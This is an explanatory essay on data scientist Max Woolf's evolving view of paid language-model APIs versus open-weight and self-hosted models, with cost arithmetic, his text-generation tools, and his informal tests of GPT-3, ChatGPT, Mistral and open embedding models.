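# Max Woolf on open-weight language models and hosted APIs

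## The choice between open weights and paid access, and Woolf's work before 2023

Max Woolf is a data scientist who blogs at minimaxir.com about generating text with neural networks, and has written software for it since well before ChatGPT. By 2026 Woolf had a fairly stable view on whether to pay a company for a language model or use one that anybody can download. Woolf's default for generating text is paid access. Woolf considers downloadable models useful as specialised tools, as cheap rentals when a subscription hits its limits, and as a "microeconomic check" on everybody else's prices (Woolf, 2026).

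### Who pays for the machine

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code that does arithmetic with them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models private and sell access. A customer's program sends text over the internet to the company's proprietary API (application programming interface) and gets text back. The company charges for the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the model reads and writes. It also buys and maintains the hardware and bears the loss when the hardware sits idle. The price covers these costs, but customers pay nothing when they send no requests. They have no recourse if the company raises the price or retires the model.

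Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its licence may limit what they do with it. Many people who use these models never download them. They pay a hosting company that runs the model and sells access through its own API. The host maintains the hardware and pays for it even when it sits idle. The customer's program uses this API in nearly the same way as a proprietary one, but several companies can sell the same model and compete on price. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API, listed 13 sellers of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash when Woolf looked in May 2026. Open weights don't guarantee such competition, though. Hy3 preview, from the Chinese company Tencent, had only one seller, and Woolf thought its very restrictive licence might be deterring others.

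The remaining option is self-hosting, where the user runs the file on a machine they own or rent. The user pays for everything, including the hours when the machine is idle.

Those idle hours matter because a data centre can split the cost of a GPU (the graphics processor that does the arithmetic) among many simultaneous customers, while someone alone at home pays all of it. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that the slow step in running a model is moving its weights into the GPU, which takes the same time for one user's token as for a hundred users' tokens.

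*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts numbers on the problem. Its break-even time is the point at which an API would have cost as much as the user's own hardware and electricity, which works out as

$$T_{\rm BE} = \frac{C_{\rm hw}}{V_{\rm daily}\,(P_{\rm cloud} - P_{\rm self})}$$

where $C_{\rm hw}$ is the price of the hardware, $V_{\rm daily}$ the number of tokens per day, and the two $P$ terms the cost per token from the API and from one's own machine. For an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, at one million tokens a day, the answer is 8,772 days. That is 24 years, far longer than anyone will want to keep the card. Volume sits in the denominator, so by simple division thirty million tokens a day would bring the wait down to about 292 days. The formula also has no term for the evenings somebody spends fixing the thing.

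The economics of self-hosting are worse for larger models. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware cost for Kimi-K2, a large open-weight model, at $240,000 for sixteen A100 data-centre GPUs. Qwen3-235B needs four, at $60,000. The paper lists the Kimi-K2 machine's output as 800 tokens a second and 506.9 million tokens a month. At that speed, the monthly total takes 176 hours, or eight hours a day for 22 working days. The machine would therefore be idle for about three quarters of the month, whereas a hosting company would sell those hours to customers in other time zones.

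An open-weight model can be too large to run at home. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, gives the size of Tencent's August 2026 model as 770 billion parameters and 1.56 terabytes. Anyone may download it, but hardly any of them will own a computer that could run it. Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop. Willison (2026) also quotes Georgi Gerganov, who maintains widely used software for running models locally, as using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 almost daily on a desktop machine for "small mundane tasks", a fair description of what local models could handle in mid-2026.

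### textgenrnn, gpt-2-simple and aitextgen

After Carnegie Mellon and a job at Apple, Woolf (2017) found it hard to prove technical ability to employers without a computer science degree, and started blogging and publishing open-source projects as evidence. Woolf then took a data science job at BuzzFeed, where the work included AI-generated fake boyfriends, according to the notes for The Gradient Podcast's *Max Woolf* episode. Woolf built three main text-generation tools, all no longer current, in spare time and with some funding from Patreon supporters.

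textgenrnn, the earliest, trained a small network from nothing on whatever text the user supplied. The network learned to predict the next character from the characters before it, and then wrote new text one character at a time. Woolf (2018) demonstrated it on 1.1 megabytes of Shakespeare. One pass through the plays took five or six minutes on a GPU and 84 minutes on an ordinary processor. The output after 50 minutes of training had the layout of a play and something close to iambic pentameter, and made no sense. A finished model was small enough to generate text on a personal computer with no GPU at all.

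In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had already learned English from a huge number of web pages, and let people download the smaller versions. People could then fine-tune these models, which means training them a little further on their own data so that they still write English but in the style of that data. The programmer Neil Shepperd wrote code to do this. Woolf waited some months for somebody to make that code easy to use, and when nobody did, he wrote gpt-2-simple.

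Woolf (2019) reported that fine-tuning even the smallest GPT-2, at 124 million parameters, ran into the memory limits of consumer GPUs. The 355-million version needed extra tricks even on server GPUs, and the 774-million version would not fit on them. Woolf's solution was Google Colaboratory, a free service that gives users a remote machine with a GPU through the browser. A user uploaded a text file, pressed a few buttons, waited about 45 minutes for the default 1,000 training steps, and had a custom model to download. Unusually, Google paid for the machine. Woolf put the normal rent for one such machine at $0.57 an hour in 2018, and aitextgen's *Helpful Notes* give $1.46 an hour for a later, faster GPU.

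The idle-time problem returned when Woolf put a model online for other people, because a GPU running day and night for a website with occasional visitors would be mostly unused. He therefore built a small web app on a Google service that charges only for the computing the app uses.

Making a bot that imitates a Twitter user also took manual work. Woolf (2020) recommended training it on at least a megabyte of that person's tweets, or tens of thousands of them. Twitter's own interface provided only the latest 3,200, so users needed a scraping script to collect more. Woolf estimated that less than 5% of the generated tweets were good, so anyone who wanted a few hundred had to generate thousands, read them all, and check that the funny ones weren't real tweets that the model had memorised. Woolf thought this was "kinda fun". Other people evidently did too. The creator of @dril_gpt2, a popular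 parody account, used Woolf's notebook, and Willison (2020) used gpt-2-simple in *gpt2-headlines.ipynb* to invent New York Times headlines in the style of different decades.

aitextgen replaced both older tools. According to aitextgen's own description it could fine-tune GPT-2 or GPT Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and could also train a miniature model from scratch in about 25 minutes on a 2020 iMac. Woolf wanted to turn it into a hosted service where anyone could build a bot in a few clicks. The obstacle was the cost of computing, and the description invites venture capitalists to get in touch. The documentation for aitextgen carries a last-updated date of April 2021, and Woolf later lost the motivation to maintain the package. For a sense of the distance since then, the largest GPT-2 it could fine-tune had 774 million parameters. Hy4 has roughly a thousand times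 as many.

### The GPT-3 post of July 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2 model, and could not run on conventional computers. OpenAI offered it only through an API, by invitation. Woolf received an invitation and published a script and a collection of raw outputs. In July he wrote *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API* in response to the many excited demos on Twitter.

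Woolf (2020) tested GPT-3 informally, using prompts about English-speaking unicorns, a scene from a Star Wars film, a selection of Woolf's own tweets, and tweets from @dril, a cult comedy account. Given only one scene from the Star Wars film, the model supplied characters and lines from much later in it. Woolf also found that a few examples in the prompt steered GPT-3 toward the desired kind of text far better than they had steered GPT-2. Woolf judged 30–40% of GPT-3's tweets to be usable as comedy, compared with 5–10% of GPT-2's.

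At those rates, getting a hundred usable tweets would mean reading between 250 and 330 candidates instead of 1,000 to 2,000, with no training run needed. But the rates reflect one person's sense of humour, applied to one kind of text without a blind comparison. Six months earlier, Woolf had estimated the rate for GPT-2 at "less than 5%". The gap between the models is large enough to hold up despite that kind of variation, but the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

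Woolf was much less enthusiastic about building anything on the model. Woolf called its 60–70% failure rate "patently unsuitable for a production application". It was also slow, because a model that size doesn't fit on one GPU. If a piece of web code takes several seconds to generate and three attempts to get right, a programmer may as well write it by hand. The @dril prompts produced racist and sexist material that took an enormous amount of time to clean up.

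The other complaints concerned the terms of access. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the eventual price, the rate limits, the typical delay, whether there would be a service guarantee, or who would own the output. Woolf ranked cost as the most important unknown, did not expect it to be low, and thought it might sink most startups that relied on GPT-3. There was a competitive problem as well. Every customer had the same model, and rivals could work out a clever prompt from its results, so a business built on a prompt had nothing to protect. (OpenAI had hinted that it would add fine-tuning.)

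Willison (2020) linked to the post as "insightful commentary" and picked out the passage on failure rates. The post has held up well as a list of things to ask a supplier, but its price forecast was too pessimistic. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens when the beta ended in 2021 and $0.02 from August 2022, which Woolf later described as cheap enough to run a business on, though not for casual use.

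Woolf thought the older GPT-2 wasn't obsolete, because people would still want a more open text generator. But GPT-3's success had "demotivated" Woolf from continuing the GPT-2 projects, which would now be impossible to market.

### Two later tests, and what kind of witness Woolf is

Woolf (2021) kept trying open models, and in June 2021 ran the old GPT-3 prompts through GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. It did worse than GPT-3 on most of them, though better than the largest GPT-2. The exception was code, which GPT-3 had written very poorly. The much smaller GPT-J wrote it very well, probably because its training data included a lot of GitHub and Stack Overflow. But GPT-J still needed a TPU, one of Google's specialised AI chips, to run at a reasonable speed.

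A year later, Woolf (2022) chose paid access. To predict whether a blog title would do well on the forum Hacker News, Woolf paid OpenAI $2 to fine-tune babbage, one of the weaker GPT-3 models, on about 55,000 past titles, half of which had scored well. The model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A full run, in which another GPT-3 model suggested up to six alternative titles and babbage scored them, cost about two cents. Woolf anticipated the objection that BERT, a free open model from 2018, could do this kind of sorting, but argued that GPT-3 was trained on the whole internet and BERT mostly on Wikipedia, so GPT-3 should handle the oddities of Hacker News better. That is plausible, but Woolf did not report running BERT on the same titles, so the post does not show whether GPT-3 did better than BERT would have.

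Because of this history, Woolf's view that the paid model is better counts for more than the same claim from a company that sells API access. Woolf had good reason to favour small custom models, having built tools for them, including aitextgen, and taken supporters' money for open-source work. Woolf also knew the work involved. Cost studies of self-hosting count graphics cards and electricity, but Woolf had also done the scraping, dealt with failed training runs and read thousands of bad tweets.

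The same history could tilt the judgement against open weights. Woolf's formative experience of them was with a model that needed a borrowed GPU and a custom dataset to produce one good joke in twenty. Someone who downloads a 27-billion-parameter model in 2026 and asks it to fix a script has none of that work to do, but a long-time user may still expect it. Woolf's projects also came in bursts, such as generating a batch of tweets or scoring a title, and paying by the token looks best for intermittent use. A company that runs thirty million tokens through the same model every day would be right to recalculate the costs.

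## 2023 and 2024: the case for starting with the ChatGPT API

By early 2023, OpenAI was clearly going to sell programmers access to ChatGPT, which had been free on the web since November 2022. Woolf expected access to cost about twice as much as GPT-3, because people thought ChatGPT was much better and would pay more. On 1 March, OpenAI set the price at a tenth of GPT-3's. Within ten days, Woolf published *ChatGPT's API is So Good and Cheap, It Makes Most Text Generating AI Obsolete*.

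The new price was $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. A fine-tuned babbage, the kind of model Woolf had used to judge blog titles, cost $0.0024, so the small custom model was now more expensive than the big general one. ChatGPT also split the same text into about 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3, which widened the gap a little. OpenAI had also undercut its own $20 monthly subscription, since $20 bought ten million tokens through the API, more than almost anyone types in a month.

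Woolf found the price "very curious" and repeated, with some mockery, the textbook explanation that OpenAI was selling at a loss to hold off Anthropic and Google. If so, customers were relying on a price that might not last.

### Three prototypes, an hour each

Woolf built three small tools before passing judgement, and published the code so that readers could check for cherry-picking. All three relied on the system prompt, standing instructions that a developer writes and the model receives before the user's first message.

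The first tool was a chatbot that played GLaDOS, the sarcastic artificial intelligence from the *Portal* video games. Its system prompt contained rules in capital letters and a threat that the model would "DIE" if it broke them. Only the opening sentence mentioned GLaDOS, so a user could switch to another character by changing that sentence.

Woolf's emotion classifier sorted a piece of text into one of eight categories, such as "sad" or "very angry". The prompt listed the categories and gave no examples. A separate API setting pushed the model towards those categories.

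Woolf had got into text generation to invent *Magic: The Gathering* cards, and had spent the past month and a fair amount of money training a new model to do it. For ChatGPT, Woolf wrote a prompt containing one real card in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The model then produced cards in that format on request, including a set that mixed SpongeBob SquarePants with ancient Roman history.

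Woolf spent about an hour on each prompt and estimated that a skilled machine learning practitioner could need days or weeks just to prototype the same things.

That is decent evidence about speed, at least for Woolf, who had years of practice at writing prompts, but much weaker evidence about quality. Woolf published no accuracy figure for the classifier, which would have needed a set of texts that people had already labelled. He introduced the card test to see whether ChatGPT could beat the custom model, but gave no score or side-by-side comparison. The post also includes no test of ChatGPT on the Hacker News titles, where babbage's score was available for comparison.

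The hour is also only enough for a prototype. In July, Woolf (2023) described work on a real product, a recipe chatbot for BuzzFeed's Tasty brand that ran on the ChatGPT API. Woolf wasted a month on LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. The library's demonstrations worked until Woolf changed them. BuzzFeed's team went back to simpler code, which immediately gave better conversations. The team still had to do the engineering around the model it paid for, although OpenAI's model itself wasn't the problem.

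### The argument and its exceptions

The ChatGPT API cut the price of generating text to roughly that of hosting a small model. Woolf had already concluded that GPT-3 with a good prompt did much better than a small custom model, and could also handle requests unlike anything in the custom model's training data. ChatGPT was at least as good, and took an hour to set up. Woolf therefore found it "very hard to economically justify not using ChatGPT as a starting point". A company could move to something more bespoke later if it needed to, and Woolf thought OpenAI was counting on customers to reason this way.

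The word "most" in the title allowed for exceptions. ChatGPT had been going down more often, and OpenAI could raise the price at any time. The model had no information about events after September 2021, and its content filters might block legitimate uses. Woolf thought companies could still gain from training their own language models in-house in such cases.

The old training data is the weakest of these reasons to leave the ChatGPT API. The Tasty chatbot got around it by searching a store of recipes for those closest to the user's question and adding them to the prompt, so the model didn't need to have seen them in training. A model that a company trains itself also has a knowledge cutoff. Filters and price rises are harder to work around, because only the supplier can change them.

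Because of the ChatGPT API, the small custom models of Woolf's own package, aitextgen, had now lost their cost advantage too. Woolf wrote that it was hard to stay motivated to maintain the package without finding another niche for it.

### How busy a rented GPU has to be

Woolf gave no figures for the claim that the API cost about as much as hosting a small model. Whether it holds depends on how much text the model handles. The arithmetic in this part is the author's own, with Woolf's prices as inputs. For a rented GPU, the break-even point is

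$$\text{tokens needed per hour} = \frac{\text{GPU rent per hour}}{\text{API price per token}}$$

If the GPU rents for $0.50 an hour, close to the $0.57 Woolf quoted for a basic cloud machine in 2018, it has to process 250,000 tokens an hour to match the ChatGPT API's price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, or $2 per million. That is about 69 tokens a second, running continuously.

| Model behind the API | Price per 1,000 tokens | Break-even per hour | Break-even per second |
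|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2021 | $0.06 | 8,333 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3, August 2022 | $0.02 | 25,000 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned babbage | $0.0024 | 208,333 | 58 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | $0.002 | 250,000 | 69 |

At the 2021 price, a GPU that produced text at about the speed of a fast reader would have paid for itself, but at the ChatGPT API's price it would have had to produce text thirty times as fast to do so.

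Idle time raises the required throughput further. If a company rents the GPU around the clock but its customers use it for only 40 hours a week, the machine has to handle about 292 tokens a second during those hours. The company could switch it off at night, but the chatbot would then be unavailable.

Labour can easily cost more than the GPU. Renting a GPU at $0.50 an hour costs $360 a month, which would buy 180 million tokens from OpenAI. Ten hours of an engineer's time at a notional $50 an hour raises the total to $860, or 430 million tokens. To match OpenAI's price, the machine would then have to average 166 tokens a second all month.

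Batching, which means serving several requests with each pass through the model's weights, makes the target of 69 tokens a second easier to reach. For example, a GPU that writes 30 tokens a second for one user falls short, but if it serves sixteen users at 20 tokens a second each, it produces 320, although each user waits a little longer. This only helps an owner who has sixteen requests at the same moment. A big job with no deadline, such as summarising an archive overnight, easily provides that many, but a small website usually doesn't.

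The formula also treats prompt and answer tokens alike, although a GPU can process many prompt tokens in one pass but must generate an answer one token at a time. Jobs with long prompts and short answers, such as Woolf's emotion classifier, are therefore cheap to run on one's own machine.

### What happened when Llama 2 arrived

The March post doesn't mention LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had announced about two weeks earlier. In *24th February 2023*, Willison (2023) quoted Meta's claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU. In *11th March 2023*, Willison (2023) linked to Woolf's post and called the economics "quite frankly weird". The same day he published *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), an essay about LLaMA. The title refers to an image generator that people could run at home. Willison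 argued that LLaMA had shown local language models to be feasible, but he expected it to remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence.

So Woolf's omission didn't matter much for a business choosing a model that month, but it matters more for the title's prediction, because work on an open model with ChatGPT's abilities had already begun. The post considers only two alternatives to OpenAI's API, a small custom model and a large one trained in-house.

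Llama 2 came out that summer, and the early evidence on cost supported Woolf's case. In *Inference Characteristics of Llama-2*, a post on the website of the coding tool Cursor, Aman compared the 70-billion-parameter version with gpt-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT API. Aman found that OpenAI's model should usually be both cheaper and faster, except for batch jobs, jobs with no prompt, and jobs dominated by the prompt, such as classification. Aman considered only cost and speed, and set aside fine-tuning as a separate reason to choose Llama.

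The founders of Cypher, a startup whose app makes chatbot versions of its users, tried Llama 2 and got a $1,200 bill from Google Cloud for August, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Free AI Isn't Cheap To Use, Companies Say*, which summarises a report in The Information. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same amount of work for about $5 a month.

The break-even formula suggests why the difference was so large. At $2 per million tokens, $5 buys 2.5 million tokens, or about 3,400 an hour over the month. If the whole $1,200 went on machines rented for the month, they cost about $1.61 an hour and would have needed to process about 806,000 tokens an hour to break even. At 3,400, Cypher's machines would have been almost entirely idle. The founders were testing an app, so their costs are weak evidence of what Llama 2 would cost a company with plenty of traffic.

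They could also have rented Llama 2 by the token. Anyscale, which sold access to the model, claimed that Llama 2 was about as factually accurate as GPT-4 at summarising and thirty times cheaper. Willison (2023) passed on the claim in *30th August 2023*, warning that Anyscale was hardly unbiased but hoping the claim would hold up. Even at a smaller discount, most of Woolf's argument for ChatGPT applies equally well to a hosted open-weight model, because the customer still pays only for use and can start with an hour of prompting. The exception is his point that ChatGPT produces better text.

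### Woolf's test of Mistral

Very little of Woolf's known writing from 2023 and 2024 deals with Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The only dated verdict found is a short passage in a December 2023 post about getting ChatGPT to answer in a fixed format, and no comparable comments on Llama or Gemma were found.

In that post, Woolf (2023) wrote that some open models could now outperform the basic version of ChatGPT. He thought they were worth a look in case the quality of ChatGPT declined or OpenAI had "another existential crisis", presumably a reference to its board firing and then reinstating its chief executive the previous month. He was more favorable to open models than he had been in March, but still treated them as a fallback.

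Woolf then tried Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, running a compressed copy in LM Studio, a desktop program for local models. He asked for the distance in miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles and the name of the answer's last digit, in a JSON layout specified in the system prompt. The model returned 383 and "three", while ChatGPT had returned 382 and "two". Woolf called this "close enough". He then tried a layout for a programming question, but the model's output didn't follow it at all. He concluded that the method might only work for simple layouts unless the model was fine-tuned for the task.

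Two prompts are a small test, and ChatGPT had an advantage because OpenAI had specifically trained it to follow such layouts. Woolf also described a possible remedy in the open-source program llama.cpp, which could restrict a model's output to text that fitted a set of rules, though this slowed generation. OpenAI didn't force ChatGPT to obey a layout. Woolf thought the technique was promising but did not report trying it on the layout that Mistral had ignored.

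The failure is more interesting as evidence about the second half of Woolf's advice, to start with the API and migrate later. His prompt worked on ChatGPT but broke when he moved it to an open model. Starting with an API is cheap, but migrating takes more work with every prompt written for it, because each line has to be retested on the new model. Some of Woolf's system prompts for larger projects ran to more than 20 lines, all of which he considered necessary. In March he had warned that companies that relied on GPT-3's quirks could not simply switch to ChatGPT. In December he objected to OpenAI's feature for letting the model choose which tools to use, partly because it tied an app more closely to OpenAI's API.

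Customers who stay with the same provider can face the same problem when a model update breaks their carefully tested prompts. In *21st February 2024*, Willison (2024) considered protection from such updates one of the biggest benefits of running one's own model. He was therefore annoyed that the terms of Gemma, Google's new open-weight model, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

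### How long the March conclusion lasted

The claim that ChatGPT produced better text was the first to become outdated. In the same month as Woolf's Mistral test, the company released Mixtral, a larger model that businesses could use freely under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison, in *Mixtral of experts*, reported Mistral's claim that it beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, which fits Woolf's remark about open models overtaking basic ChatGPT. ChatGPT had open competition within nine months, although Woolf had said it would make most other models obsolete.

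By then OpenAI was also selling GPT-4, so a customer who wanted the best text still had a reason to pay. Meta narrowed the gap in quality in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Willison (2024), in *23rd July 2024*, wrote that its 405-billion-parameter version was competitive on benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version he expected to run comfortably on consumer hardware had 8 billion parameters. Someone who wanted the quality of the large version would in practice still pay for a hosted model, but could now choose the provider.

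The case against self-hosting for small and irregular jobs held up better, as Woolf's own work shows. In February 2024, Woolf (2024) tested whether offering ChatGPT a tip, or threatening it, made it better at writing stories of exactly 200 characters. The incentives ranged from $500 to world peace, and the results were inconclusive. Woolf generated about 6,200 stories with GPT-3.5. Including the prompts, that is roughly a million tokens, which would have cost about $2 at the March 2023 price. Batch jobs like this suit a rented GPU, but Woolf could have saved at most $2 by renting one.

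In a second part of the experiment, Woolf used GPT-4 both to write articles and to grade them. Here Woolf did complain about cost, and left a typo in the prompt because rerunning everything would be "very expensive". An open model might have made the rerun affordable, but Woolf didn't report trying one. That June, Woolf (2024) did choose an open model over OpenAI's paid equivalent, but for embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a program search texts by meaning.

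## May 2025 to February 2026: Claude for text, open models for embeddings and as a fallback

Woolf was still paying for generated text in 2025. That May, in *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* (2025), he described how he used large language models (LLMs) as a senior data scientist at BuzzFeed and as a blogger. When he did use one, it was usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

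Woolf preferred Claude to the ChatGPT models because it sounded less "robotic" and answered coding questions much more accurately. He described his evidence as anecdotal and published no side-by-side test. Both products are proprietary, so the comparison isn't evidence about open-weight models.

Woolf avoided the ChatGPT website and used the developers' interfaces because they let him write a system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. He usually set the temperature to zero. Software for running open-weight models also has both controls, so they don't explain why he wanted Anthropic's API in particular.

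### Three BuzzFeed jobs

BuzzFeed's site curators had created new categories and subcategories and wanted thousands of articles sorted into them. None of the articles had labels yet, so Woolf couldn't train a conventional classifier. He wrote a script that put the entire taxonomy in Claude's system prompt, with a sentence asking for the best match, and sent the details of one article at a time.

For another job, Woolf had found hundreds of groups of similar articles by statistical methods and needed names for them. He sent Claude five articles from each group and asked for a title and description that fitted all five. Then a BuzzFeed writer wanted help with questions such as whether a sentence should have an em dash. Woolf pasted the company's whole style guide into the system prompt and told the model to cite the rules it used.

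Each prototype took an hour or two, including testing. Woolf thought the taxonomy would otherwise have taken days, because someone would have had to label articles by hand. Refinement took longer than the prototype. He still advised coworkers to have a person check any peculiar output. He called the article labels appropriate, the cluster names excellent and the style-guide citations accurate, but gave no error rate for any.

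The taxonomy job had long prompts, short answers and no deadline, the conditions Aman had found favourable to running Llama 2 oneself. Woolf paid anyway, perhaps because the potential saving was small. As a rough example with invented figures, 5,000 articles at 2,000 tokens per request would use ten million tokens, which would cost $30 at $3 per million. An engineer who costs $50 an hour would use up that saving in 36 minutes of setting up a free model.

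A hosted open-weight model would have needed almost no setup, but Woolf doesn't report trying one on any of the three jobs. He had little reason to, since only $30 was at stake.

### Embeddings on a rented GPU

At BuzzFeed, Woolf also used embeddings to find similar articles and build recommendation models. He named the open models nomic-embed-text and gte-modernbert-base as examples of how much embeddings had improved.

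An embedding model works much like a chatbot's language model until the last step. A chatbot uses its internal state to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats this for every token of the answer. An embedding model reads the text once and outputs a list of numbers taken from its internal state. Its developers have usually trained it further on pairs of texts, so that related texts get similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones.

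Woolf's models produced 768 numbers per text. If a program scales each list $a$ and $b$ to length 1, it can measure their similarity with one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} a_i b_i$$

The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. Finding an item's nearest matches means repeating this calculation with every other item and keeping the highest scores.

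Woolf published three worked examples. The first, from June 2024, covers Pokémon. *The Best Way to Use Text Embeddings Portably is With Parquet and Polars* (2025) covers *Magic* cards, and *Predicting Average IMDb Movie Ratings Using Text Embeddings of Movie Metadata* (2025) covers films.

| Collection | Open model | Texts | Hardware | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, June 2024 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 1,302 | T4 GPU on Google Colab | About half an hour |
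| *Magic* cards, February 2025 | gte-modernbert-base | 32,254 | Cloud GPU | Not stated |
| IMDb films, June 2025 | gte-modernbert-base | About 242,000 | L4 GPU on Google Cloud at $0.28 an hour | 21 minutes, about $0.10 |

The Pokémon took longest per item because Woolf included everything known about each creature, and the median entry was 3,781 tokens long. The film records were much shorter, and the GPU processed about 190 of them a second.

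These jobs largely avoid the idle time that hurts self-hosting elsewhere. Woolf needed the GPU for 21 minutes and could then hand it back, because searching the results doesn't require one. The *Magic* embeddings occupy 94.49 MB of memory, and Woolf's MacBook compared one card with all 32,254 in about a millisecond.

He did not compare the price with that of a paid embedding API. If the average film record had 200 tokens, the whole collection would come to about 48 million tokens, and an API would have to charge about a fifth of a cent per million to match Woolf's ten cents. An API that cost fifty times as much would still have charged only $5. As with the BuzzFeed articles, the bill is too small to affect the choice for a hobby project, but it starts to matter for somebody who has to embed a few hundred million documents.

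The reasons Woolf gave were mostly technical. OpenAI's paid model had accepted 8,192 tokens at once since 2022, while a popular free one accepted only 512, too few to fit the data for almost any Pokémon. In February 2024, Nomic AI released an open model under a permissive licence that also accepted 8,192 tokens, and Woolf wrote that it beat OpenAI's in academic benchmarks. Willison (2024) linked to the Pokémon post and quoted Nomic's claim that its model outperformed a newer OpenAI embedding model. Woolf also complained that OpenAI's API sends embeddings as text, which adds delay and uses more bandwidth. When he saved the *Magic* embeddings as text, the file grew from 94.49 MB to 631.5 MB.

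Another reason, which Woolf doesn't spell out, is that a supplier can retire a hosted model. Embeddings from different models normally can't be compared, so a company that has stored millions of them would have to recompute them all. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely. Woolf did write in 2024 that embeddings from permissive open models would continue to thrive even if the generative AI industry crashed.

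Woolf never ran a paid embedding model on the same collections, so the examples show that the open models were usable but not that they were better than paid ones. The open models' limits were obvious in a search for films similar to Disney's *Frozen*, which returned the sequel and then mostly unrelated films called *Frozen*.

In the film post, Woolf also tried to predict each film's average rating out of ten. Guessing the overall average every time gave a mean squared error of 1.637, equivalent to being off by about 1.28 points. The best model built on the embeddings reduced this to 1.074, or about 1.04 points. Woolf then trained a tiny language model, with 5 million parameters, from scratch on the film records alone, and it did slightly better, with an error of 1.026.

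So for this job a small custom model beat a pretrained one, two years after Woolf had declared most small custom text generators obsolete. But the margin was small, and Woolf used the model's lowest error on the test films, before it got worse, which makes the result look better than it is. A job applicant on Reddit, whose rejected take-home assignment had inspired the post, had already reached 1.096 on roughly the same data without any embeddings.

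### What would happen if OpenAI collapsed

The May 2025 post also has Woolf's clearest argument for open-weight models as a fallback. He was answering Ed Zitron, an AI industry critic who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

Zitron's case is mostly about money. In Where's Your Ed At, he wrote that OpenAI spent $9 billion in 2024 to make $4 billion, including $2 billion on running its models and $3 billion on training them. He also wrote that AI companies lost money even on paying customers. In *The Generative AI Con*, he estimated that fewer than 4% of ChatGPT's users paid, assuming it had 300 million monthly users. In *Reality Check* (2025), he saw no evidence that OpenAI had a marketable agent product, let alone one that could earn $3 billion by the end of the year. He had also argued in *Godot Isn't Making it* that generative AI had no killer apps and that its underlying architecture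 was a dead end.

Woolf summarised this as a claim that the industry was doomed because language models had no real-world use, which is stronger than some of what Zitron said. In the podcast episode *OpenAI Is Not A Real Company*, Zitron described the money in generative AI as "real, but it's small". A product can be useful to many people and still earn too little to pay for its data centres. Woolf thought so too, and accepted that the companies might never give investors a return, but he and Zitron disagreed about how useful the models were.

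Woolf then imagined that OpenAI and every other provider collapsed and nobody ever released a better model. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and DeepSeek R1 would still exist. He wrote that they performed comparably to ChatGPT and were "valid substitute goods". Specialist hosts such as Cerebras and Groq could run them and "actually make money" on each query.

The claim of comparable quality was reasonable for the date, if a little loose. DeepSeek updated R1 at the end of that month, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Deepseek R1-0528* (2025) described the new version as on par with OpenAI's o1. By then OpenAI had released o3, a stronger model. ChatGPT was also a lower standard than Woolf's own, since he preferred Claude. He reported no test of R1 or Qwen3 on the BuzzFeed jobs, and this claim is his only known judgment from 2025 on the quality of either. No judgment of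 his from that year is known on Google's Gemma models or on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger version close to its own proprietary o4-mini on core benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, judged the models clearly good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for, but he relayed many reports of trouble with other work, including tool use, and found that they knew very little about the world. Even when two models have comparable benchmark scores, a customer could switch to the open one for some tasks and be quite unhappy with it for others.

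Woolf gave no figures for the profits of Cerebras or Groq, but Zitron's own numbers offer him some support. If OpenAI took in $4 billion and spent $2 billion running its models, a company with the same sales and running costs but no training to pay for would have had $2 billion left for staff and other expenses. However, Zitron also argued that Microsoft, Google and Amazon bore a large part of the industry's costs, so the true cost of running the models may have been higher than $2 billion.

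A host can't count on charging OpenAI's prices either. The Hacker News commenter counted seven companies already selling the updated R1 through OpenRouter. The newsletter Obsolete had argued earlier in 2025 that DeepSeek made it harder for American AI companies to become profitable before their products turned into commodities. Hosts of open-weight models sell a commodity from the start. But Woolf's argument depends only on some of them staying in business, and if their customers find the models useful, prices can rise enough for that to happen.

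The assumption that nobody trains anything new spares the hosts the $3 billion that Zitron counted for training, but it leaves their customers with models that are never updated. In the same post, Woolf describes using polars, a fairly new programming library, for his data work and finding that language models kept inventing polars functions based on pandas, an older library with far more examples online. A model frozen in May 2025 would have this trouble with every library that came later, unless its users pasted in the documentation each time.

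Woolf's reply therefore supports the claim that language models would outlast OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence that a customer in 2025 could switch to an open-weight model without noticing a difference.

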